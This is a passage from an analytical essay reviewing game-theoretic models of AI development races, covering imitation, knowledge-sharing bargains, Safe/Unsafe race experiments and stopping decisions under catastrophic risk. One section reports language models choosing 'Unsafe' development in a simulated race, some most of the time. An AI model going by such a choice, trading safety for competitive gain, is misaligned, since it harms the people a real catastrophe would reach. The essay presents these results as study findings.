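|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.79 | 22% | 0.34 |
| 2 years | 0.45 | 45% | 0.40 |
| 1 year | 0.29 | 66% | 0.39 |
| 6 months | 0.16 | 86% | 0.28 |
| 10 weeks | 0.07 | 97% | 0.13 |

Slow copying makes the frontier move faster. Each firm does less research when the firms are level, but they are level so much more often that overall progress speeds up. Progress is fastest when copying takes about 19 months. If copying takes less than about eight months, progress is slower than it would be without copying.

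Aghion and colleagues find the same rise and fall in growth as copying increases in most versions of their model, including those where leads can grow without limit and leaders also do research. Heavy copying always drives growth towards zero, just as research falls towards zero in Gan's model when labs publish everything at once. The main exceptions to the initial rise occur when price competition is close to perfect, where even a little copying can slow growth.

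Profits after a rival catches up also affect the pace. If copying takes six months on average and tied firms collude to earn 5 each, the frontier advances 0.21 times a year. It advances 0.28 times a year if they earn 3 each, and 0.38 times if a price war leaves them with nothing, which is faster than in any of the cases without copying. The frontier may therefore advance quickly in a market where rivals soon catch up and then undercut one another, because firms can earn money only by moving ahead again.

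Growth economists welcome this speed because customers get better products, but the firms would prefer slower development. Their joint profits in the example never exceed 10, however advanced the technology becomes. If they decided together and nobody could copy, they would do research only until one of them was ahead and then stop. Business stealing is therefore enough to make development faster than the competitors would choose together, even when there is no finish line and every lead is temporary.

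Two extensions bring the model closer to AI. The first makes it harder for followers to catch up as the gap grows, which could happen if AI speeds up the leader's research. Leaders and level firms then do more research, because a longer lead is safer, while followers do less. The firms are level less often, and a little copying is more likely to speed up growth.

The other extension lets a leader keep an innovation off the market so that its rival can't learn from the product. Aghion and colleagues find that this can be profitable, but never for a firm whose latest innovation puts it only one step ahead. An AI company with a large lead could have the same reason to keep its best model private.

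### When diffusion calms a race

Imitation may give developers less reason to take great risks in an AI race, because a lead that vanishes in months is worth less, but it also keeps rivals close. In the standard model's public-information case, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, so imitation makes the leader safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

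Suppose that a race starts with full enmity, a lead of 0.3 and a 70% risk of disaster, and that copying then cuts the lead to 0.1. If copying also makes losing less painful, so that enmity falls to 0.5, the risk rises to 80%. If enmity falls to 0.2 instead, the risk drops to 50%.

Whether copying raises or lowers the risk depends on when it happens. Copying before the decisive step brings rivals closer together, while copying after it reduces the value of having been first. If the winner of a race to superintelligence could shut out its rivals for good, earlier leaks would make the race closer without making the prize smaller, and the risk would rise. If there is no such step, the same leaks make the race closer and the prize smaller, and fast copying can remove most of the reason to hurry.

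Rivals also take more precautions when luck affects who wins. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, evenly matched rivals at a decisiveness of 5 take full precautions once enmity falls to 0.4. In the standard model, they take none at any enmity above zero, so reducing the prize would not make them more careful unless it were removed completely.

Diffusion is most likely to calm a race if rivals copy within months, can still copy after the most important advances, and can't settle the outcome with a small lead. Copying that takes a year or two may be the worst case, because leads then last long enough to be worth winning but not long enough to discourage rivals from trying to catch up.

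These conclusions combine models of research speed with a separate model of safety, so they are weaker than results from a single model containing both. They also leave out the danger from the follower's own system. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, includes a safety choice: states decide whether to deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower uses a risky technology only if it catches up. In those cases, diffusion could make the leader less hurried but add danger from the follower's system.

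### Sharing knowledge to keep a laggard out

A leader could also use diffusion deliberately, by sharing some of its knowledge in return for a rival's promise not to race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models this bargain between two states. The model has no fixed number of rounds, but it does have a hidden finish line. In each round, a state chooses whether to do research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Every discovery brings lasting benefits and has a fixed chance of being transformative AI. The first state to develop transformative AI then receives a reward in every round, and the other suffers a loss.

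Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both return to racing. The leader knows it will arrive first, and the laggard gets tested technology without paying for research. Accidents become rarer because only one state is experimenting.

The states can always avoid a race if the ordinary benefits of AI are small and the gap is large enough, because the laggard then either accepts the deal or gives up on its own. If the benefits are larger, a laggard would keep researching even without hope of winning, and the deal may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is very close would rather try to win, and a leader that is far ahead has so little to fear from a race that it would not keep sharing.

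In one numerical example, the deal holds only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If the gap is one discovery, the laggard breaks the deal, and if it is three or more, the leader does. If the loss from coming second falls from 4 to 1 per round, the deal fails at every gap, because the leader no longer minds a race enough to share. Higher stakes can therefore make cooperation possible, whereas in the standard model a more valuable win only adds risk. If the ordinary benefits of AI are too large, however, the deal also fails at every gap.

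Paying the laggard to stay out can fail where sharing succeeds. If the leader pays instead of sharing, the laggard falls further behind with each discovery, until its threat to race no longer worries the leader and the payments stop. A laggard that expects this will refuse the deal from the start. Sharing keeps the laggard close enough to punish the leader for breaking the deal. Stafford and Trager find other cases in which only payments work.

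The bargain between the states can survive even when the leader can't see whether the laggard is secretly doing research, provided that transformative AI is far off or accidents are likely or severe. In another version, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, and the leader instead shares on a fixed schedule. This deal can also work, but it may collapse through bad luck if the leader has nothing new to share when a transfer is due.

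States in this model cannot choose a safety level. Each round of research has a fixed chance of causing an accident, so a state can reduce the risk only by not doing research. The bargain also depends on the leader's ability to withhold its knowledge. If the laggard can get the same knowledge through distillation or theft, the leader has little to offer, so uncontrolled diffusion may rule out this way of avoiding a race.

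Stafford and Trager take their real-world example from the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave states access to civilian nuclear technology if they gave up nuclear weapons. Several countries were close enough to a bomb to demand something in return, and the superpowers added the promise of civilian cooperation after those countries objected to the first draft. It is less clear whether the promise reduced the danger. Some studies find that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, although one of them also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

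## Races that pay in every round

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) combines income before the finish, which the standard AI model leaves out, with a choice about safety, which the growth models leave out. Two teams need W rounds of development to reach supremacy in some area of AI, and the first to get there wins a prize B. In every round until then, the teams also share a market worth b in proportion to their speed.

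In each round, a team plays either Safe or Unsafe. Playing Safe costs c and moves the team forward at speed 1. Playing Unsafe costs nothing and moves it at a higher speed s, so a team that always plays Unsafe finishes in W/s rounds. However, a team that plays Unsafe may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability of a setback is p for a team that always plays Unsafe and p/2 for one that plays Unsafe half the time.

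Han and colleagues mostly use b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5. With these numbers, a team's income in one round, before any setback, is:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Team plays Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Team plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

An Unsafe team takes 60% of the market against a Safe one. Two Unsafe teams earn twice as much as two Safe teams because neither pays for precautions, so only the risk of a setback can make safety worthwhile for the pair.

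Each team in the model always plays Safe, always plays Unsafe, or plays conditionally, starting with Safe and then copying its rival's previous move. Evolutionary dynamics is used to predict which strategy prevails. Players occasionally compare payoffs with another player and tend to copy whoever earns more. They also sometimes switch strategies at random, which keeps any strategy from disappearing permanently. The prediction is the long-run mix of strategies in the population.

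### When the prize is close

If the prize is much larger than the income along the way, the income hardly matters. Two teams that play the same way share the prize. If both play Unsafe, they reach it s times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − p. They are therefore better off if both play Safe when

p > 1 − 1/s.

Safe play needs a higher risk than this to spread through the population. Suppose a team is equally likely to meet a rival that always plays Safe and one that always plays Unsafe. A Safe team gets half the prize against a Safe rival and nothing against an Unsafe one. An Unsafe team gets the whole prize against a Safe rival and half of it against an Unsafe one, which is three times as much, and it gets there s times as fast. Safe play does better only if

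p > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5, the two risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. At a risk of 60%, both teams play Unsafe, though both would be better off playing Safe. Below 33%, even teams that decided together would play Unsafe, and Han and colleagues advise against enforcing safety there. They consider regulation unnecessary above 78% because teams play Safe anyway.

With N teams, the first threshold stays the same and the second becomes 1 − 1/(NHs), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. For five teams, the second threshold is 94%. Adding teams therefore widens the range of risks at which they underinvest, because one reckless team can take the prize from all the careful ones.

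Conditional play makes no difference in a short race. A conditional team plays Safe in the first round and falls behind an Unsafe rival. It then copies the rival's speed but never closes the gap.

The first threshold also depends on how the model treats time. Payoffs are averaged per round, so reaching the prize in two thirds of the time counts as winning a prize 1.5 times as large. That makes sense if teams can enter another race as soon as one ends. If there is only one prize and it is worth the same whenever it arrives, two Safe teams always do better than two Unsafe ones, but Safe play spreads only if the risk is above 67%. Teams would then underinvest in safety at every risk up to 67%, instead of only between 33% and 78%.

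### When income outweighs the prize

The table shows average payoffs per round for different lengths of race, with B = 10,000 and p = 60%.

| Rounds to the prize | Both teams Safe | Unsafe team against one that always plays Safe | Unsafe team against a conditional team | Both teams Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51 | 61 | 61 | 31 |
| 10,000 | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.40 | 1.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

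In a race of 100 rounds, a team does better by playing Unsafe whatever its rival does. At 10,000 rounds, it still gains by playing Unsafe against a rival that always plays Safe, but it does better by playing Safe against a conditional rival. At a million rounds, it no longer gains by playing Unsafe against either rival.

At this level of risk, Unsafe play is no longer the better choice against an always-Safe rival once the race lasts longer than 25,000 rounds. Against a conditional rival, the threshold is 5,000. Because a round has no fixed length, comparing the market's total income with the prize is more useful. In this example, the threat of retaliation keeps teams safe if the market brings in at least twice the value of the prize during the race, which takes 5,000 rounds. Without that threat, the market would have to bring in ten times the value of the prize, which takes 25,000 rounds.

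In very long races, the prize no longer affects the calculation. Teams do better collectively by playing Safe if p is above 2c/b, which is 50% here. Conditional teams hold their own against Unsafe ones if p is above c/b, or 25%, while teams that always play Safe do so only above 64%. Between 25% and 50%, conditional play makes two teams more careful than they would jointly choose to be. With three teams, this range extends to 75%.

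Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in such cases. But their measure of social welfare includes only the developers' payoffs, and a setback in the main model harms only the team that caused it. If customers or bystanders also suffered, extra caution could be worth the payoffs developers would give up.

The model also allows for inspections. Suppose an inspector catches Unsafe play half the time, and a team that is caught loses its income for that round. In a very long race, this lowers the threshold for conditional teams from 25% to 17%, and teams that always play Safe then outperform Unsafe ones at any level of risk. In a short race, the same inspections change nothing, even if a team that is caught loses its income for many rounds, because the prize is worth much more than that income. Taking a careless company's products off the market may therefore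 work only if the company depends on selling them.

The model probably makes conditional play look stronger than it is. A conditional team runs no risk of a setback, even if it copies an Unsafe rival for almost the whole race. If it ran the same risk as its rival, its threshold in a very long race would rise from 25% to 50%. The threshold rises in the same way if an Unsafe team's disaster also destroys its careful rival's earnings. Shared danger makes Unsafe play more common in long races, because being careful no longer protects a team from its rival's disaster. The journal version, *To Regulate or Not* (2020), reports that the broad difference between short and long races remains when teams share the damage.

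In this population, any team may meet any other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) instead place up to about a thousand players in networks. When every player has the same number of neighbours, the results barely change. When a few players have far more connections than the rest, Unsafe play becomes less common at almost every combination of risk and speed, in both short and long races. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through a few well-connected companies. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, so this result may apply better to the many firms that build products with it.

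### People in the same race

Han and Elias Fernández Domingos later tested a version of this race with human players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant ran a company and competed with one other person. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which round would be the last. Races averaged about nine rounds.

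Playing Safe moved a company forward one step and playing Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps, with the same incomes per round as in the first table above. The company with the most steps at the end won a prize of 100 units, which tied companies split. Only winners and tied companies could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

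*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study that Han and Fernández Domingos co-wrote, gives the evolutionary model's predictions for these races. The table compares these predictions with what people did from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices by participants | Unsafe choices predicted by the model | Expected earnings if both always play Safe | Expected earnings if both always play Unsafe |
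|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 99.2% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 55.8% | 98.0% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 56.4% | 1.9% | 59 | 7 |

Before the experiment, the two researchers predicted that people would play Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They found no difference. The model predicts a collapse in Unsafe play between these levels, and comes close to people's behaviour only with very noisy imitation. People's willingness to gamble, which the researchers measured beforehand, did not predict their choices.

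The 10% group played Unsafe more often, but the comparison is less reliable because the researchers added this group later and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two. The difference is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for participants' backgrounds and for the influence that members of a pair have on each other.

Choosing Unsafe could be reasonable even when the maximum risk was 90%. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice is enough to win outright and carries only a 10% risk of a setback. Its expected payoff is about 99 units, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout. The risk is much higher for a player who chooses Unsafe in every round.

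#### Copying and falling behind

Participants responded more clearly to each other than to the level of risk. The odds that a participant played Unsafe more than doubled if the rival had done so in the previous round. In the researchers' planned analysis, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others overall, the effect was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both people were inclined to take risks from the start.

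The evidence that falling behind drives risk-taking is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step by which a participant trailed raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This result is only just statistically significant, and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out participants' first-round choices. Among participants who had just played Unsafe, however, those further ahead were more likely to play Unsafe again.

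Participants get ahead by playing Unsafe, so leaders are more likely to be people who take risks anyway. This could hide some of the effect of falling behind. Assigning head starts at random would separate the effect of position from participants' willingness to take risks. For now, the experiment gives modest support to Roussel and colleagues' prediction that a laggard may race while the leader pauses.

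### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models (two from OpenAI, three from Google and two from Anthropic) play the same two-player game. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself, which gave 60 sequences of moves per model. The researchers compared the first five rounds with those of the human participants.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
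|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | between 73% and 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

Several models reacted to risk much more strongly than people did. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time at a maximum risk of 10% and almost never at 90%. Gemini 3 Flash always played Unsafe at 10% and did so 54% of the time at 90%. But GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 12% to 15% of the time at every risk level.

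People played in far more varied ways than any single model. The researchers grouped similar sequences of moves into eleven patterns, and human participants showed all eleven. All of Claude Opus 5's sequences fell into two patterns, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe almost exactly as often as people did, but it barely responded to its rival's last move, which was the best predictor of what people would do. Of the seven models, Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to people in this respect.

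#### Races with three to five companies

Only the two OpenAI models played the version with more companies. In races with three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither steadily increased its Unsafe play as rivals were added, whereas teams in the standard race model with no information take more risk with each added rival.

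These figures are a poor test of that prediction. Each combination of model, group size and risk had only ten races. Larger groups also split the same market among more companies, so the incentives changed along with the number of rivals. When every company plays Safe, each earns a third of a unit per round in a group of three but loses 0.2 in a group of five.

GPT-5-nano showed some sign of responding to falling behind. It played Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. But when the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, leaders played Unsafe 63% of the time and companies in last place 50%. Pham and colleagues suspect that the leaders in those races were simply the companies that had already taken more risks.

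#### What the models understood

Describing the executive in the prompt as very daring instead of very cautious raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The choices in the table therefore show how each model responds to one particular prompt, and are weak evidence of how it would advise a real company.

It is also unclear how well the seven models in the table followed the game, because Pham and colleagues report no test of this. They tested a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The seven models may have done better.

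### Why repetition may not bring safety

In repeated play, a company may hold back if it expects its rivals to answer recklessness in kind. In this game, however, retaliation is a weak punishment. When a rival switches from Safe to Unsafe, an Unsafe team's income falls from 2.4 to 2 per round, which is still twice what it would earn if both teams played Safe. Retaliation might work better if the punishment were harsher, as it is in some formal models of repeated competition between AI firms.

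Copying can also prolong a mistake. Suppose two conditional teams are playing Safe and one plays Unsafe once by mistake. The other copies it in the next round, while the first returns to Safe, and they take turns playing Unsafe for the rest of the race. If people do copy their rivals, as the experiment suggests, recklessness can spread from one company to others as easily as restraint can.

The experiments also can't show how people behave when income matters more than the prize, because the whole market was worth only 36 units over nine rounds, little more than a third of the prize. In the example with a 60% risk, the market had to be worth twice the prize before conditional play kept teams safe. The game that people and language models played was therefore a short race for a large prize, even though it paid in every round. The prize was worth £2, and the choice between Safe and Unsafe changed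 a participant's income in any one round by about 3 pence, so executives with billions at stake may behave differently.

In the experiments, a company's recklessness could harm only that company, and only if it won or tied. A company could protect itself by staying slightly behind, but a real catastrophe would also harm the runner-up. The experiments therefore leave out one of the two causes of haste in Gan's model, the danger that each company imposes on others.

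In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $120 billion a year. By a rough calculation that uses the numbers from the example and assumes no revenue growth, conditional play would keep two such companies safe in a race for a $1 trillion prize only if the prize were at least 17 years away. Revenue growth would shorten that time, but a company that expects to win such a prize within two or three years is still in a short race.

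## Deciding when to stop while profits keep flowing

Two models of a disaster that harms every developer differ on whether the danger makes developers hold back. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) assumes that the first developer to deploy artificial general intelligence takes the market, and finds that even an enormous danger doesn't delay deployment. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model a race with no finish line or single prize, and find that greater danger usually makes firms stop earlier.

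### Deploying because the rival would

Tan starts from real options theory, which treats an investment as a right that a firm can use now or later. Under this theory, a firm should usually wait if the outcome is very uncertain and it can't undo the investment. Tan wants to explain why the United States and China seem to do the opposite with AGI.

In the model, two players each decide when to deploy AGI, at a cost of I. The system is safe with probability q, which rises with the time spent on safety research. A safe system is worth V, of which the follower gets a share S and the leader, who deploys first, gets the rest. An unsafe system costs each player D. The expected payoffs are

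leader: (1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I

follower: SqV − (1 − q)D.

A player wants to lead if the leader's payoff is higher. Both payoffs contain the same expected loss, (1 − q)D, so it drops out of the comparison, and a player deploys as soon as

V > I/((1 − 2S)q).

Tan calls this the cancellation effect. The condition doesn't contain D, so players deploy at the same value of AGI even if a disaster would be a hundred times worse.

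Suppose deployment costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, a disaster costs each player 100 and the follower gets nothing. Players deploy once AGI is worth 12.5, but the leader expects to gain only if AGI is worth at least

(I + (1 − q)D)/((1 − S)q) = 37.5.

When AGI is worth between 12.5 and 37.5, a player deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". At a value of 25, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower 20, so each player would rather lead. If a disaster does 200 in harm instead of 100, the region extends from 12.5 to 62.5. Two players who decided together would wait even longer, until AGI was worth 62.5 with the smaller disaster or 112.5 with the larger, because they would count the harm to both.

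Players deploy even sooner if each believes that its own system is safer. Suppose a player thinks its system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75% chance. Letting the rival go first then adds 5 points to the risk of disaster. The value at which the player deploys falls from 12.5 to 6.25 if the loss from a disaster is 100, and to zero if the loss is 200. A larger loss from disaster therefore makes a player deploy sooner, as long as it trusts its own system more than its rival's.

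### Why small disasters do not deter

Tan doubts the common expectation that a limited AI accident, or "warning shot", would make developers more careful. If the accident only convinces developers that a full disaster would be worse than they thought, it raises D, which has no effect on when they deploy. Such an accident could even make them deploy sooner if each trusts its own precautions more than its rival's.

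An accident might also lower players' estimate of q. In the example, a fall from 80% to 50% would raise the value at which they deploy from 12.5 to 20. They would wait longer because AGI seemed less likely to pay off, but they would still ignore the harm from a disaster.

Tan expects a warning shot to work only if it leads governments to change the payoffs. One way is to share the prize, which removes the suicide region in the example if the follower gets at least 40% of AGI's value, or 44% if the loss from a disaster is 200. Another is to penalize the leader for an unsafe deployment. A penalty of 50 would raise the deployment value from 12.5 to 25, and a penalty of 200, twice each player's loss from a disaster, would raise it to the 62.5 the players would choose together. Tan concedes that nobody could put up enough money to cover global ruin, so the full penalty could work only for smaller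 disasters.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a voluntary scheme, funded by gains from the race, that would speed up safety research. In Tan's model, better safety narrows the suicide region but also brings deployment forward. Raising the chance of a safe system from 80% to 90% shrinks the region from 12.5–37.5 to about 11–22.

The weak point in Tan's argument is that it leaves out the option of both players waiting. A player compares only deploying now with letting its rival deploy an equally dangerous system now. If neither deploys, nobody loses anything and safety research continues. At a value of 25, a player that expects its rival to wait would rather wait too, since deploying would leave it 10 worse off. Tan justifies the omission by assuming that the race is already under way and the rival will press ahead by default. The RAND model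 instead lets countries choose caution before the race begins, and mutual caution can then be stable.

Tan's own comparison with nuclear deterrence supports this criticism. In a nuclear standoff, a state that doesn't strike first can expect peace to continue, so the more destructive a war would be, the less willing it is to attack. Whether the danger of AI deters developers therefore depends on whether a rival would respond to restraint by holding back too.

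### A firm that can stop and keep its profits

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that holds back can influence its rival. Two firms develop a technology at the same constant speed, so a firm's technology level equals the time it has spent on development. Either firm can stop at any time but can't restart, and after stopping it keeps selling the technology it has. A firm's profit rises with its own technology level and falls with its rival's.

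Development risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk depends only on the more advanced firm's level, and it disappears once both firms have stopped. It is as if disaster strikes at some unknown level of development, which any further step might reach.

Consider a firm whose rival has already stopped. It earns a flow profit of P a year and discounts the future at a rate r, so stopping now is worth P/r. If it continues for a short time dt, all its later profits rise by a fraction g × dt, where g is the proportional gain in profit per year of development. However, a disaster destroys everything with probability λ × dt, where λ is the hazard. The value of continuing, compared with stopping, is therefore

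(P/r) × (g − λ) × dt.

The firm continues development as long as the proportional gain in its profits exceeds the hazard. If another year of development would add 5% to its profits, the firm continues when the hazard is 3% a year and stops when it is 7%.

The discount rate doesn't affect when a firm stops, because the firm gains and risks fractions of the same future income. The amount it earns doesn't matter directly either, but a firm that earns more may have proportionally less to gain. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, better technology lowers production costs. Firms in a larger market stop earlier, because they already have comfortable margins and a further cut in costs raises their profits by a smaller percentage.

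### How far competition pushes the frontier

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, Fudenberg and Koh can put limits on how far the more advanced firm goes.

- **The upper bound** is the level at which two evenly matched firms would each see no gain in continuing, even if the other stopped at once. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too, so neither goes any further. The firms behave as if each always believed that its rival was about to stop.
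- **The lower bound** is the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had never begun. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a more advanced rival never reduces a firm's proportional gain from progress. The last firm still developing therefore has at least as much reason to continue as a firm with no active rival.

For an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that two firms divide a market of fixed size. If their technology levels are x and y, the first firm's share is

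e^(0.1x)/(e^(0.1x) + e^(0.1y)).

A firm one level ahead has 52.5% of the market. The hazard is 0.01 times the level of the more advanced firm, so it is 1% a year at level 1 and 5% at level 5.

With this formula, a firm's proportional gain from progress is 0.1 times its rival's market share. For evenly matched firms the gain is always 5%, which equals the hazard at level 5. If the rival had never left level 0, the gain for a firm at level x would be 0.1/(e^(0.1x) + 1), which equals the hazard at a level of about 4.0. Competition therefore pushes the frontier to between about 4.0 and 5, with a 7.7% to 11.8% chance of a disaster along the way.

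In this example, both firms continue until level 5. A firm raises its profits by at least 5% for each level it delays stopping. Its rival then stops slightly later too, but this costs the firm at most 2% per level.

If the firms decided together, they would stop at level 0. The market doesn't grow, so progress by both firms earns them nothing. At level 5, each has the same half of the market it started with, after taking an 11.8% chance of losing everything. But neither firm can safely stop at 0 alone, because the other would continue to about level 4.0 and raise its share from 50% to 60%.

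The whole gap between 0 and 5 comes from business stealing. When two level firms advance together, each gains 5% from its own progress and loses 5% from its rival's, but each counts only its own gain when deciding whether to continue. Unlike the labs in Gan's model, each firm weighs the full hazard, because a disaster would destroy all its future income whichever firm caused it.

The table changes one number at a time.

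| Case | Stop if firms decide together | Lower bound | Upper bound | Chance of disaster at the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0 | 4.0 | 5 | 11.8% |
| Hazard rises twice as fast | 0 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 6.1% |
| Market share half as sensitive to technology | 0 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 3.1% |
| Each level also adds 3% to a firm's profit | 3 | 6.4 | 8 | 27% |

When the technology is twice as dangerous, the firms stop at half the level and the total risk falls by almost half. In Tan's model, by contrast, a worse disaster doesn't delay deployment. If the technology also makes each firm's business more valuable, the firms would develop it to some extent even if they decided together, at a risk of 4.4%. When they compete, they still go five levels further, because business stealing adds the same 5% to each firm's incentive as before.

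In these cases, the hazard depends only on the more advanced system. In an extension, Fudenberg and Koh let every firm that is still developing add to the hazard. When one firm stops, the race becomes safer for its rival, which may encourage the rival to continue. If the hazard in the original example halved whenever one firm stopped, the upper bound would rise from 5 to 10.

### When a stop takes time to notice

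The upper bound depends on each firm seeing immediately that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that the news arrives after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses business and the danger continues, because its rival is still developing.

If the delay is long enough, both firms racing until disaster strikes is an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh calculate how long for a technology so dangerous that each firm would stop if it knew the other had stopped. The hazard is constant, each year of a firm's own progress raises its profits by a proportion a, and each year of its rival's progress lowers them by b. Endless racing is then an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than

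(λ − a + b)/(ra).

In the paper's numerical example, the annual rates are 100% for the hazard, 50% for a, 25% for b and 10% for discounting, so the critical delay is 15 years. With a hazard of 10% and the other three rates at 5%, it is 40 years. A greater hazard makes the critical delay longer, so endless racing is harder to sustain when the technology is more dangerous. Slow news alone seems unlikely to cause a race to certain disaster between firms that trust each other to act rationally.

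Shorter detection delays can still do harm. Each firm would like to stop second, since it can advance a little further before it learns that its rival has stopped. Both may therefore continue past the upper bound, each waiting for the other to stop. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under certain conditions on profits and the hazard, the average overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the delay, so it shrinks toward zero as detection gets faster.

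### Doubts about the rival

A firm may also doubt that its rival would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm is rational with some probability and otherwise keeps developing whatever the danger. A rival whose leaders saw no danger would behave the same way. How rational firms behave depends on how much they trust each other. With the numbers from the example above and an average delay of two years, their behavior falls into three zones.

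- **Below about 9%**, no rational firm ever stops. Stopping first means losing business to a rival that will probably continue, so disaster is certain.
- **Between about 9% and 17%**, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop immediately and another in which they never stop. What they do depends on what each expects of the other.
- **Above about 17%**, stopping together is still an equilibrium, and two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. If each thinks there is an even chance that the other is rational, the probability is at most 4%.

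These thresholds are low because racing in this example brings disaster after a year on average. A firm has so little to lose by stopping that even a small chance of its rival following makes stopping worthwhile. Trust doesn't remove the danger if one firm really will never stop, because its rival can't prevent the disaster by stopping alone.

Faster detection can reduce cooperation when trust is weak. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If a firm takes more than about 2.3 years on average to learn that its rival has stopped, rational firms can agree to stop at once. If it takes between about 7 months and 2.3 years, they never stop, because each would rather continue until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. If it takes less than about 7 months, a firm is willing to stop first because a rational rival will soon follow.

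Tan also argues that monitoring can let a leader take more time over safety if it learns that its rival is far from AGI, but a laggard that learns the leader is close may deploy an unsafe system to avoid losing. Firms sprint in Tan's model because the winner takes the whole prize, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's result comes from each firm's wish to stop second.

### Danger that continues after development stops

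The danger may not end when development does, because a system already in use might still cause a disaster. In that case a firm that stops earns P a year but still faces the hazard, so its business is worth only P/(r + λ). Another step makes the hazard permanently higher. The firm continues while its proportional gain exceeds

(the rise in the hazard per level)/(r + λ).

Suppose the discount rate is 5% and each level adds one percentage point to the yearly hazard. If there is no danger yet, another level lowers the value of the firm's business by 20%, far more than the 5% an evenly matched firm in the illustration gains. If the hazard is already 15% a year, another level lowers that value by only 5%, and at higher hazards the firm gains by continuing. Fudenberg and Koh describe this as having nothing left to lose. They expect a severe but constant danger to have no effect on the race, because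 stopping would not reduce it.

### What depends on the single prize

In Tan's model, whether a firm deploys at an expected loss depends on the size of the prize. The follower gets nothing and still suffers any disaster, so even a losing deployment can be better than waiting. If the follower gets a large enough share, the "suicide region", where firms deploy at an expected loss, disappears. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that stops keeps a profitable business, so it doesn't have to choose between a losing deployment and getting nothing.

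As in the growth model by Aghion and colleagues, business stealing is enough to make the firms go further than they would choose together, even when there is no single prize and neither firm can ever win the market outright.

Tan's claim that the size of the disaster doesn't matter rests on a different assumption, that the rival will deploy whatever the other player does. The loss then cancels out of each player's decision, even if the players share the prize equally. Once a firm expects its rival to respond to a stop, the danger affects its decision again, and a warning shot that raised both firms' estimate of the hazard would make them stop sooner. If trust is very low, each firm again expects its rival to continue, and both may race to certain disaster even without a final prize. If the danger persists after development stops, a warning shot that reveals a high existing hazard could prolong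 the race.

The upper bound on the frontier also holds only if stops are permanent. A real AI company can restart development, and Fudenberg and Koh expect that the threat of restarting could support either a much earlier stop or a race beyond the bound.

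## Firms that can slow down and speed up again

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh drop their earlier model's assumption that stopping is permanent. Two firms earn profits continuously, the competition has no end, and each firm can change its speed at any time in response to the other. Waiting is also more useful than in the earlier model, because safety knowledge advances while the firms hold back.

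### Capability and the safety threshold

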